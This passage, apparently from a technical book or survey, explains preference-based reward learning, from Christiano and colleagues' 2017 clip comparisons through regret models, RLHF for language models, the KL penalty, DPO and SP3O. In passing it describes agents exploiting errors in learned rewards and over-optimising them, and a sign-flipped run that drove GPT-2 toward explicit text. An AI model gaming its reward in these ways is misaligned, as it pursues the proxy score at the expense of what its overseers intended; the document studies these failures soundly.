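| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.843 | 2.13 | 1.85 |
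| 5 | 0.993 | 0.944 | 5.01 | 2.88 |
| 10 | nearly 1 | 0.950 | 10.00 | 3.00 |

The random-answer term makes little difference for clips of similar quality, but it limits the damage from a single wrong answer when the clips are far apart. With a difference of 5, a contrary answer pushes each step's reward with a force of 0.99 under the plain formula, where the maximum is 1, and 0.11 under the adjusted one. The smaller push helps if the answer was a slip. It also slows learning if the network's prediction was badly wrong and the person was correcting it, although repeated corrections would still add up.

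### How one answer reaches single steps

The loss depends on a clip's rewards only through their total. Raising the predicted reward of the first step by 0.1 therefore has exactly the same effect on the loss as raising that of the last. If the person prefers the first clip, the slope of the loss under the plain formula is

−(1 − P) for every step of the preferred clip, and +(1 − P) for every step of the rejected one.

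When P = 0.731, training on the answer raises each predicted reward in the preferred clip and lowers each one in the other clip, with a gradient of size 0.269 at every step of both clips. The random-answer term changes this size but keeps it equal across steps, so a single answer doesn't show which moment of the clip the person liked.

Comparisons can separate the rewards of individual steps because the same kinds of step recur in different combinations. For example, a person might compare clips of a table-wiping robot, each three steps long, in which every step is wiping, idling or knocking over a glass. The reward model is a list of three numbers, one for each kind of step. All start at 0, and each answer moves them by 0.2 times the force. In the first comparison, the person prefers a clip of three idle steps to one in which the robot wipes twice and knocks over the glass. In the second,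 the person prefers a clip in which the robot wipes twice and then idles to one of three idle steps.

| | Wiping | Idling | Knocking over the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first answer | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| After the second answer | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.10 |

The first answer makes the estimated rewards worse, because wiping takes up two steps of the rejected clip and so loses more than the glass does. The second answer puts wiping, idling and the glass in the right order, which the two answers together logically require. If two steps of wiping and one of idling are worth more than three of idling, then wiping is worth more than idling, and the first answer is possible only if the glass is worth less than idling.

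A neural network uses the same weights to predict the reward for every step. When an answer changes those weights, the predictions for similar-looking steps change too, including steps in clips that no person has seen. A few hundred answers can therefore cover millions of steps, but a mistaken inference about one step also spreads to others like it.

If the arm always swings wildly just before a glass falls, and both always appear in the same clip, nobody can tell from the answers whether the person minds the swing or the breakage. The learned reward may then penalize both. Christiano and colleagues noticed a helpful version of this effect, in which behaviour that usually precedes a high reward receives some reward itself. They suggest this may be why agents trained on 1,400 programmed answers did slightly better on the robot tasks than agents trained on the true reward.

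### What the answers leave undetermined

Adding 3 to the predicted reward of every step raises the total for each 25-step clip by 75. The difference between any two clips' totals doesn't change, so the predicted probability that one is preferred to the other doesn't change either. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't reveal this constant, however many are collected.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step is harmless if the agent always acts for the same length of time, because every policy gains the same amount. It can be disastrous if the agent's behaviour determines when the task ends. Suppose a robot in a maze receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the exit. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, and the robot now does best by never leaving. Subtracting a constant can instead make an agent end a worthwhile task as soon as possible, perhaps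 by falling over.

Christiano and colleagues removed endings of this kind from their tasks because an episode that stops when the robot falls reveals part of the goal. The change also made the constant harmless. They then set the average predicted reward to zero. Comparing clips of different lengths could also determine the constant, since the longer clip would include more of it, but only if people judge clips by their total reward.

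Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so in that sense the scale of the reward is arbitrary, as Christiano and colleagues say. But the logistic formula does give the scale a meaning, since a difference of 1 between two clips corresponds to people splitting 73 to 27 between them. The method estimates how strongly people prefer one clip from how often they disagree with themselves or each other. If they never disagree, larger rewards always fit the comparisons better, because larger differences bring P closer to 1, and only other constraints on the network stop the rewards from growing.

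Relative sizes matter more, since they can change what the agent should do. Suppose a robot can take either a safe route worth 1 or a risky one that is worth 0 half the time and x the other half. If each clip shows a single outcome and the person makes no errors, they rank x above 1 and 1 above 0. That ranking fits both x = 1.5, where the risky route averages 0.75 and the robot should avoid it, and x = 3, where it averages 1.5 and the robot should take it. Clips that contain several outcomes can help, because the person may then have to compare two safe results with one lucky and one unlucky one. Otherwise, the system has to infer relative sizes from how often the person makes errors, so it learns more from someone who makes occasional errors than from someone who makes none.

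Asking people how strongly they prefer a clip seems to solve this. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) object that labels of 1, 0 and 0.5 do not record the strength of a preference, so they allow any value from 0 to 1 and keep the same loss. A label of 0.87 is fitted best when P is also 0.87, which happens when the totals differ by 1.9. Each graded answer therefore sets a target for the size of the difference as well as its sign. Cao and colleagues report higher rewards on simulated robot tasks than with fixed labels.

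However, the program they describe for generating graded labels bases the grade only on the winning clip's reward, not on the difference between the two clips' rewards. Two excellent clips of nearly equal quality can therefore produce a label close to 1, which trains the network to score them far apart. People giving graded answers would also have trouble keeping a consistent scale, the problem that led Sugiyama's team to discard the size of its ratings.

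### Do people add up rewards?

The derivation rests on the assumption that people compare clips by the total of some reward over each one. This was true by construction in the 2017 experiments where a program with access to the true reward gave the answers, but it is a hypothesis about psychology when people give them.

Christiano and colleagues told contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they saw in it. For the Atari games, they told contractors not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation, so having more lives or being on a later level did not count. The two clips usually began in different states, so without this instruction a contractor might have preferred an agent that did nothing in a winning position to one that played well in a losing position.

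Other instructions fit the assumption less neatly. For the one-legged Hopper robot, the first priority was movement to the right, and height decided the matter if two clips were "roughly tied". Say that contractors treat distances within 15 centimetres of each other as roughly tied, and compare these three clips:

| Clip | Distance moved to the right | Height |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 cm | Low |
| B | 90 cm | Medium |
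| C | 80 cm | High |

B beats A on height, C beats B on height, and A beats C on distance. No set of total rewards can reproduce this cycle, because if C's total exceeds B's and B's exceeds A's, then C's exceeds A's. A reward model therefore has to treat at least one of these answers as an error, even though the rater carefully followed the instructions. Such cases were probably rare enough not to matter much for Hopper, but they show that even simple instructions can describe preferences that no reward function can produce.

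The opposite problem arises when people take into account things that the reward leaves out. The racing game Enduro awards points only for passing cars, but human labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing one, because they were judging what the driving would lead to.

### The case for regret

In 2022, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who had designed TAMER, generalized this objection with several colleagues in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They called the sum of rewards within a clip its partial return and argued that people instead judge a clip by how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available.

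In Mountain Car, for example, the usual reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top. Any two ten-step clips that end before the top therefore total −10, and the summed-reward formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Suppose both clips start at the bottom of the valley, from which reaching the top takes at least 100 steps. In one, the car backs up the opposite slope and then needs at least 90 more steps. In the other, it drives towards the summit, slides back and still needs at least 100. Someone who understands the task will prefer the first clip.

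To express this, Knox and colleagues use the expected returns V(s) and Q(s, a) for the best possible policy, written V\* and Q\*. The regret of a clip is

regret = sum over steps t of ( V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) ),

and the person prefers the first clip with probability

P = 1 / ( 1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂) ).

If there is no randomness or discounting, the regret is V\* at the start, minus the rewards collected, minus V\* at the end. For the car that backs up, this is −100 + 10 + 90 = 0. For the car that presses forward, it is −100 + 10 + 100 = 10. The formula now predicts an almost certain preference for the car that backs up.

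Each term of the regret is the negative of the advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues used, except that the advantage is measured against the best policy instead of the agent's current one. No action can beat the best policy, so this advantage is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. Sugiyama's team had also scored conversations by action values, but without subtracting the value of the starting point.

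Regret also distinguishes good decisions from lucky ones. A driver who runs a red light and meets no traffic arrives as early and collects the same rewards as one who found the light green. Running the light still adds to the driver's regret, because regret is averaged over what could have happened.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models by teaching Mechanical Turk workers the rules and point values of a small delivery game on a grid, then asking them to choose between short clips of play. Since the researchers knew the rewards, they could calculate both the partial return and the regret of every clip. Regret predicted the workers' choices better, and reward functions learned by assuming regret led to better play. The researchers also proved that unlimited answers generated by regret are enough to recover a reward function equivalent to the original, while answers generated by partial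 return are not always enough. The safe and risky routes show how partial return can fail even when people make no mistakes.

The study supports regret fairly strongly for tasks like the one it used. But that task was a small grid with known point values, where most people can see the best route at a glance. Neither formula describes a newcomer to Mountain Car who judges by progress towards the summit. Christiano and colleagues had their Atari contractors play each game for five minutes first, because short clips often did not show what the game was about. However, five minutes is not enough to learn optimal play.

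Regret is also harder to compute than a total, which requires only the predicted rewards in the clip. Computing regret requires the values of the best policy under the reward model, and these change whenever the model does. In principle the system has to solve the whole control problem again at each step of fitting, so practical versions use approximations.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

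If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that methods based on summed reward have worked so well. In 2023, Knox, Stone and others proposed an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The summed-reward formula adds up r̂ over each clip, and the regret formula has the same structure but adds up the advantage of the best policy, A\*. So when a network is trained with the first formula on answers that follow the second, the r̂ it learns is an estimate of A\*, not of the reward.

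An agent that maximises A\* as a reward still behaves well. Every best action earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the agent can reach the highest possible total, 0, only by acting optimally throughout. It may even learn faster than with the original reward, because A\* penalises a bad move immediately. In Mountain Car, the original reward is −1 whatever the driver does, while A\* penalises pressing towards the summit as soon as the driver does it when it is the wrong move. The agent could also skip reinforcement learning and take the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state, which Knox and colleagues consider the simpler and more appropriate use.

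Comparisons leave a constant undetermined, which causes trouble here too. If the estimated advantage is slightly too high, so that the best actions earn 0.1 instead of 0, an agent in a task that can end will collect more reward by going round in circles than by finishing. Knox and colleagues found that treating the advantage as a reward does little harm if the method deals with this kind of error.

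This account fits Enduro, where people favored clips that showed progress before the game rewarded it. It cannot explain why agents trained on 1,400 answers from a program slightly outperformed those trained on the true reward, because the program compared clips by their total reward. A more likely cause in that case is that credit was spread over all the steps of a clip.

By 2025 the same group of researchers was also studying whether people could learn to answer as a given formula assumes. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox, Stone and others reported three studies in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They showed people each clip's total reward or its regret, trained them to use one or the other, or changed the wording of the question. All three methods had a significant effect on how well the answers matched the chosen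 formula. Showing people the figures requires already knowing the reward, so it is useful mainly as a test of what is possible, but anyone who collects comparisons can use training or wording. The 2017 instruction to judge only what happens in the clip was an early attempt of this kind, though Christiano and colleagues did not measure how closely the contractors followed it.

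## The training loop of Christiano et al.

The reward model is trained on comparisons of clips that the agent produces, but the agent needs the reward model to learn. Christiano and colleagues handle this circular dependency by running three processes at once. One trains the policy on predicted rewards, another sends pairs of clips to a person to compare, and the third refits the reward model to the person's answers.

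Trajectories pass from the agent to the process that asks the questions. Answers pass from there to the reward model, whose latest weights go back to the agent. (The questioning process needs the weights too, to choose its pairs.) The agent never receives an answer directly. In outline, with n standing for the number of questions due:

1. Create a policy and three reward models, all with random weights.
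2. Run the untrained policy, ask a person to compare pairs of clips from its behaviour, and store the answers.
3. Fit the reward models to these answers. On Atari, make 200 passes through them before going on.
4. Start the three processes below and run them side by side until training ends.

The agent:

5. Let the policy act, recording observations and actions.
6. Give each step a reward, the average of the three models' normalised predictions.
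7. Update the policy to increase the sum of these rewards. Go back to 5.

The questions:

8. When n new questions are due, draw 10n pairs of clips from the recorded trajectories.
9. Have each reward model predict the person's choice for every pair.
10. Show the person the n pairs on which the three predictions vary most.
11. Store each choice or tie, and drop each "can't tell". Go back to 8.

The reward models:

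12. For each model, draw a random sample of the stored answers.
13. Adjust the model's weights to fit its sample, and check the fit on answers it has not seen.
14. Pass on the new weights. Go back to 12.

Because the processes run asynchronously, the agent can keep training while a contractor is deciding or away. The drawback is that an answer may concern behaviour the agent has already abandoned. The queue of clips could also sometimes run out, in which case the contractors' instructions were to refresh the page after a minute.

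### Training on a reward that keeps changing

Each refit of the reward model can change the reward for a given step, which in ordinary reinforcement learning stays the same throughout training. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient methods, which had already worked on problems with changing rewards. Such a method runs the current policy, scores the new experience with the latest reward model, and then makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. A method that reuses old experience would have to rescore it after every refit, as Wirth and colleagues did.

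Christiano et al. used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari, a relative of the method Pilarski used to train an artificial arm. It played 16 copies of the game in parallel and updated the policy every five steps. For the simulated robots, they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

Christiano et al. kept the settings that worked with ordinary rewards, except that they added an entropy bonus to TRPO, a small extra reward for unpredictability. TRPO normally relies on its small updates to keep the agent exploring. But if the policy has settled on one way of moving and the reward model then changes its estimate, the agent may no longer try the alternatives. A policy that picks between two actions with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69, and one that picks the same action 99 times in 100 has an entropy of 0.06. With the bonus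 set at 0.01 per unit of entropy, as on all but one of the robot tasks, the first policy earns about 0.006 more per step. That is too little to outweigh a clear difference in predicted reward, but enough to keep a policy from settling when the predicted rewards are nearly equal.

The comparisons don't fix the scale of the reward for the agent's purposes, but the scale matters in practice, partly because of the entropy bonus. If the predicted rewards doubled during training, the bonus would count for half as much relative to them. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predictions to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. With the Atari value, they could keep the learning rate and entropy bonus they used with the real game score.

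### Three reward models and the answers they miss

Each of the three reward models trains on its own random sample of the stored answers, drawn with replacement and equal in size to the full set. Some answers therefore appear several times in a sample and others not at all. With n stored answers, the chance that a particular answer is missing from a given sample is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 37 percent, for large n.

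Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction 1/e of the data for each model as a validation set. Sampling with replacement misses about the same fraction, which suggests that the held-out answers are the ones each draw missed, though the paper doesn't say so. They adjusted a penalty on large weights, which keeps a network from memorising its data, so that the loss on held-out answers stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. If the training loss is 0.40, the held-out loss should be between 0.44 and 0.60. Above that range, the network is memorising and the penalty has to rise. Below it, the penalty can fall. A fixed penalty would be hard to choose in advance because the number of answers grows during training, and a setting that suits 500 answers may not suit 5,000.

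The reward model was in real danger of memorising the answers. On Atari, it typically processed one answer for every ten steps the agent took, or about 5 million over a run of 50 million steps. There were 5,500 answers in all, so it processed each one about 900 times on average.

The agent's reward is the average of the three models' outputs, which are normalised first so that a model with larger outputs does not dominate. Averaging also gives some protection against reward exploitation, except when all three models share the same mistake. If one model wrongly gives a step a reward of 3 and the other two give it 0, the agent receives a reward of 1.

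### When to ask

The first comparisons use clips from an untrained policy, since no other exists. They made up 25 percent of all comparisons on the robot tasks, or 175 out of 700, and numbered 500 on Atari. The clips show little more than random flailing, but training the agent on an unfitted reward model would be worse. Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid "irreversibly learning a bad policy". Such a policy can persist because an agent that stops trying an action also stops producing the clips that would show that action's value.

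After that, the rate of questions falls. On the robot tasks it is proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000),

where T is the number of steps so far. The rate halves by step 2 million and halves again by step 6 million. The Atari schedule has 5 million in place of 2 million, which puts about half of the questions after the initial 500 into the first quarter of a run. Early answers improve all the training that follows them, but the agent keeps reaching new situations, such as a later level of a game, so the questions can't stop altogether. With human contractors the schedule was only approximate, because they worked at uneven rates.

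New answers can also have too little influence on the reward model when it trains on many old ones. On Atari, it trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that a few hundred about a new situation would carry enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 answers, it had stopped training on the first 2,500. It may then lose what it learned from them, which matters little as long as the agent doesn't return to its early behaviour.

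### Choosing pairs by disagreement

For every question it asks, the system draws ten candidate pairs. Each reward model predicts the probability that the person will prefer the first clip, and the pairs with the highest variance across the three predictions go to the person. Suppose the candidates for the one-legged Hopper robot include these:

| Pair of clips | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance |
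|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling forwards or falling backwards | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.107 |
| Long low hops or short high hops | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.027 |
| Standing still or moving right | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.0003 |
| Two nearly identical hops | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The rule selects the two ways of falling. It sensibly skips the identical hops, which a rule based on predictions near 50 percent would have selected. But if the robot has already learned not to fall, the answer about falling won't change its behaviour, while the answer about hops could determine which gait it practises for the rest of training.

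The expected value of information, the ideal that Akrour and colleagues also had to approximate, takes this into account:

value of a question = (sum over answers of P(answer) × return of the best policy given that answer) − return of the best policy without asking.

With deep networks, an exact calculation would mean refitting the reward model and retraining the agent for each possible answer to each candidate question. Choosing the 525 later questions on a robot task, from ten candidates each with two possible answers, would take 10,500 training runs. Christiano and colleagues call their rule "a crude approximation" and report that it did worse than asking at random on some tasks. They left the better rule to future work.

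In their survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) say that a question should ideally maximise the expected information gain. This is a weaker requirement than being useful to the agent, since the question about falling might meet it. The variance of three predictions is also a rough measure of the models' uncertainty. The three networks have the same design and share much of their data, so they can all make the same error. The variance would then be low, and the system would have no reason to ask.

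### From clips to whole answers

Two years later, a team at OpenAI that included Christiano and Amodei applied the method to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters, to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The policy's observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token.

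Labellers now compared complete pieces of text. Each labeller read a prompt and four continuations and picked the best, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. All four continuations began from the same prompt, so they shared a starting point, which Wilson and colleagues had needed a simulator to arrange.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) did the same for summaries, with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the approach to general requests and introduced InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

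| Work | What the person judges | When the answers come | What scores zero on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Two clips of one to two seconds | Throughout training | The agent's steps |
| Ziegler and colleagues | The best of four texts | Throughout, or all beforehand | The starting model's texts |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two summaries | In large batches | Summaries written by people |
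| Ouyang and colleagues | A ranking of four to nine answers | Mostly before reinforcement learning | The labellers' own answers |

These reward models kept the choice-probability formula but gave the whole answer a single score, without dividing it among the tokens. The undetermined constant is then no longer a problem, because each answer receives its score once, whatever its length, so adding 3 to every score doesn't favor longer or shorter answers. But the reinforcement learning algorithm must still determine which tokens in a 75-token summary made it good.

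To prevent memorisation, Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model with only one pass through the answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted even in one pass when they shuffled all the pairs together. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so each answer appeared eight times. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt as a unit, which also meant that the model had to process only nine answers instead of 36 pairs.

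### A penalty for drifting

The 2017 agents started from random behaviour, so they had nothing to preserve. A language model starts out able to write, and training on a learned reward can destroy that ability. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained on a modified reward,

R = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and ρ the model it started from. The average of the logarithm over π's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved. Suppose π makes each of the 75 tokens in a summary 20 percent more likely than ρ did. The logarithm is then 75 × 0.182 = 13.7, and with β at 0.1, one of the values they used, the penalty is 1.37. Since they scaled r to a standard deviation of 1 on ρ's texts, the summary has to be considerably better than usual to be worth the change.

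The penalty does what the entropy bonus did, because a model that always produced the same text would be far from ρ. It also keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the style tasks it was part of the goal, since labellers judged only the style and the penalty kept the story coherent. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to sound positive without the penalty, it produced lines such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

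A coding error showed how well the penalty preserves fluent writing. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty. The model kept writing natural English while it was trained towards the lowest score. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to halt training.

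Christiano and colleagues had kept the reward model accurate by continuing to ask people to compare segments of the policy's recent behavior. The penalty instead keeps the policy close to behavior that the existing comparisons cover, which made it easier to train without continually collecting new ones.

### Batches in place of a continuous stream

Ziegler and colleagues first tried to keep collecting human comparisons during training. They collected three quarters of these answers in the first half of training and refitted the reward model 19 times. Each refit started from GPT-2 and used every answer so far, not just the latest 3,000. They sampled the texts for comparison from the current model, without selecting them by disagreement between reward models.

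For style, collecting answers continuously during training worked no better than collecting them all beforehand. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the model trained on continuous answers, 71 percent of the time according to the paper's introduction and 64 percent according to its table of results. The researchers still gave up continuous collection, because a bug in any one of the interleaved processes stopped the others, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model had already learned from the bad answers. They proposed batches instead: collect answers, fit the reward model, train the policy with the reward model frozen, then collect more answers about the new policy's outputs. They also noted that batches would suit existing methods for choosing informative questions.

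Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting comparisons in batches, which gave them time to train and check their labellers. Ouyang and colleagues say the cycle can repeat indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. By then, the process was closer to a sequence of stages than to the continuous loop of 2017.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an account of current practice from August 2026, describes the same arrangement, in which a reward model is fitted to pairs, its score is applied at the end of the answer, and a KL penalty is spread over the tokens. Researchers still study when to refit the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it at intervals as the policy moves away from the texts people judged. In its experiments, longer intervals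 gave better results, and loosening the KL penalty alone did not achieve as much. Most of these experiments used a second reward model in place of a person, so they provide little evidence of how human labellers would respond to the changing texts.

### Leaving out the reward model

The KL penalty has a mathematical consequence that made the reward model itself dispensable. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is

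π\*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The best policy takes the starting model and multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that grows with its reward. Ziegler and colleagues had used this formula to check how close their training came to the optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually shortened to DPO, turns it round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

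r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over all possible answers. But the choice-probability formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. This leaves

P(first preferred) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −β · [ log(π₁/ρ₁) − log(π₂/ρ₂) ] ) ),

where π₁ and ρ₁ are the probabilities that the two models give the first answer. The only unknown is the policy. One can therefore fit it to the comparisons with the same cross-entropy loss that Christiano and colleagues used for their reward model.

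With β at 0.1, the bracket must equal 10 to predict a 73 percent preference. For two answers of 75 tokens each, this is a small change per token. Every token of the preferred answer becomes about 7 percent more likely, and every token of the other about 6 percent less likely.

DPO thus drops most of the 2017 loop. It has no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, and its basic form involves no new questions. The starting model remains in the formula, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as built in through that model. The survey also describes training with DPO as simpler and more stable. The 2023 paper reports that DPO matched or outperformed existing methods with almost no tuning. It leaves open how well the policy handles unfamiliar prompts compared with one trained on an explicit reward, and whether a slight late decline in one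 experiment was over-optimisation. Over-optimisation is possible without a separate reward model because an agent can also exploit errors in a reward that is implicit in its own weights.

### Segment comparisons without a reward model

DPO's derivation doesn't carry over easily to robots. If two clips begin in different states, their values of Z differ and no longer cancel. The formula also assumes that the policy alone determines the output. This is true for text, but a robot's clip depends partly on chance, which the policy can't control.

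Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, present a method for this case, which they published in August 2026. The name stands for Segment Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization. Like the 2017 loop, it compares short segments that may start anywhere. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and cut its trajectories into segments of L steps.
2. Pair the segments at random and ask for several judgements of each pair.
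3. Convert the share of judgements for the first segment into a difference D, by inverting the logistic function. If 37 of 50 judgements favour it, D = log(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05.
4. Update the policy so that the actions in the first segment become more likely if D is positive and less likely if it is negative, with larger changes for larger D. Limit how much each action's probability can affect the update.

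The answers act on the policy directly, without a reward model or a critic. The method also differs in assuming that people judge a segment by its rewards plus what they expect to follow if the agent carries on as it is. This assumption lies between the summed-reward and regret models. The person has to guess how the agent will continue, which is easier than knowing the best possible play.

Such guesses may be wrong, and Assmus and colleagues use this to analyse how long a segment should be. With N steps of viewing per round, a discount factor γ and a guess that is off by at most ν, the error in estimating the policy's value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

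(1 / (1 − γ)) · √( L log(2/δ) / N ) + γ^(L−1) · ν.

Longer segments reduce the second term, because the guess concerns a more distant future. With γ at 0.99, it falls from 0.96ν at five steps to 0.61ν at fifty. But the first term more than triples, because the same viewing time covers a tenth as many segments. In their tests on the simulated Half-Cheetah robot, the best length did rise as N grew. Christiano and colleagues had chosen the shortest clips for which judging time rose in proportion to length. With shorter clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening.

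On three simulated robots, SP3O beat every other method at the longest time horizon with at least one of three segment lengths. The other methods, which included an online version of DPO, compared whole trajectories. In a second test, the team trained a language model to produce less toxic text, using single sentences as segments. SP3O did better than online DPO and about as well as P3O, an earlier method for whole answers, and it gained an advantage over both as the texts got longer.

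Like SP3O, the methods it was compared with had no reward model, so the experiments don't show whether SP3O improves on the 2017 loop. The experiments also used far more judgements than people could give. With runs of 1,000 steps and segments of 50 steps, each round involved 900 pairs and 50 simulated judgements of each pair, or 4.5 million judgements over the 100 rounds. At four seconds per judgement, a person would need 5,000 hours. Christiano et al. (2017) used only 700 human answers on each robot task, because a reward model can keep scoring new behaviour between questions.

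Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires many queries throughout training, which restricts it to settings where feedback is easy to obtain. They suggest that fixed rules or another AI system could supply the answers. They also suggest choosing the pairs more carefully, much as Christiano et al. (2017) did by training several reward models and requesting comparisons of clips on which the models disagreed.

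## What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested their method mainly on tasks that already had a reward function, so they could measure how well the agent learned. They hid the reward from the agent and trained it either on comparisons from human contractors or on synthetic labels from a program that knew the reward. They compared both with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, aiming to perform nearly as well with far less information.

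Eight of the tasks used simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and the other seven were Atari games. The robot tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum, which was about as hard as the tasks in earlier work, to making Ant, a four-legged robot, run. Their true rewards were simple functions of distances, positions and velocities, and most were weighted sums. Christiano and colleagues say that a simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks, but they used a neural network so that the same set-up could also learn goals with no simple formula.

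### Keeping the goal out of the environment

Several of the standard robot tasks end the episode when the robot falls over, which can reveal the goal even if the agent never sees the reward. Christiano and colleagues let these episodes continue after a fall and added a penalty for falling to the hidden reward, so the agent had to learn from comparisons that falling was bad.

They did much the same on Atari. The game still restarted after the last life, but the agent received no signal when it lost a life or when the game ended, so its play formed one continuous episode. The program that answered comparisons counted the end of a game as a penalty, except in Pong.

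Atari games show the score on the screen, where a reward model could learn to read it, so Christiano and colleagues covered it with a black patch in all seven games. They also hid the number of enemy ships left in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

Christiano et al. removed the penalty for large joint forces from the standard robot rewards because the contractors could not see those forces in a video. This was reasonable, but it meant that everything the hidden reward measured was visible in the clips, so the experiments could not show what happens when part of the goal is invisible.

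### What the contractors knew

The contractors, who were unfamiliar with the tasks and the algorithm, received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and a general instruction to judge only what happened in the clip. For Swimmer and Cheetah, the robot had to move right as fast as possible. For Ant, the first priority was for the robot to stand upright or, failing that, to keep its centre high. Speed to the right decided the comparison only if both robots were upright or neither was.

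The contractors' instructions covered some awkward cases. If an Atari clip began after the player had died, contractors were to treat it as average play, but if it might contain even one frame of the death, it was "definitely bad". In Reacher, a robot arm has to keep its tip near a red dot, and contractors were told that a clip where the tip was near for a while and then far was worse than one where it stayed at an intermediate distance. Suppose the tip is 2 centimetres from the dot for half of one clip and 18 for the other half, and 10 centimetres away throughout another. A reward that falls in proportion to distance gives both clips the same total, but contractors were supposed to prefer the steady one. To fit their answers, a reward model has to reduce the reward more for each extra centimetre when the tip is already far away.

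The researchers could therefore put each goal into words before they started. As in Pilarski's experiment with the artificial arm, the people giving feedback were passing on a goal that somebody had already specified. The results show whether people can teach an agent a known goal by comparing short clips, and provide less evidence about goals that people recognise but cannot describe.

### Robots trained on 700 answers

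On all eight robot tasks, agents trained on a reward learned from 700 comparisons nearly matched the average performance of agents trained on the true reward, though their progress was less stable and varied more.

Human answers were usually slightly less useful than the program's. Depending on the task, 700 human answers were about as useful as 350 to 700 of the program's.

On Ant, the contractors' comparisons led to significantly better results than the program's. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to their instruction that contractors put standing upright first. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less, presumably because the program weighed it against speed while the contractors gave it priority. If so, the better result owes more to the researchers' instruction than to the contractors' own sense of how to teach a robot to run.

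Each human-feedback curve behind this result shows a single run, while each curve for synthetic labels or the true reward averages five runs on the robot tasks. Since training on learned rewards varied more than usual, one good or bad run could account for a modest difference between people and the program. One of the researchers gave the feedback on Reacher and Cheetah because the team was short of time, so people who did not know the method gave feedback on only six of the eight robot tasks. Progress on Hopper was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual schedule.

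The most puzzling result was that agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels, which a program generated from the true reward, did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward itself. One peer reviewer of Christiano and colleagues called this "highly unexpected", because generating labels from the true reward should only have lost information. The reviewer was not satisfied with the suggestion that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded the steps leading up to success.

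In the published version, Christiano and colleagues add that the difference may instead come from subtle changes in the relative scale of rewards or from the entropy bonus. They describe adding the bonus when agents learned from the reward model, so the agents trained on the true reward apparently had no such bonus. They do not report a run with the true reward and the same bonus, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

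### Mixed results on Atari

The Atari agents had to learn from images, and their results were more uneven. Contractors compared 5,500 pairs of segments per game. The table shows what the contractors had to look for and how the agents did when a program made the comparisons instead.

| Game | What counted as good play | Result with synthetic labels, compared with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Shooting enemy ships without getting shot | Equal or close, even with 3,300 labels |
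| Pong | Getting the ball past the opponent | Equal or close, even with 3,300 labels |
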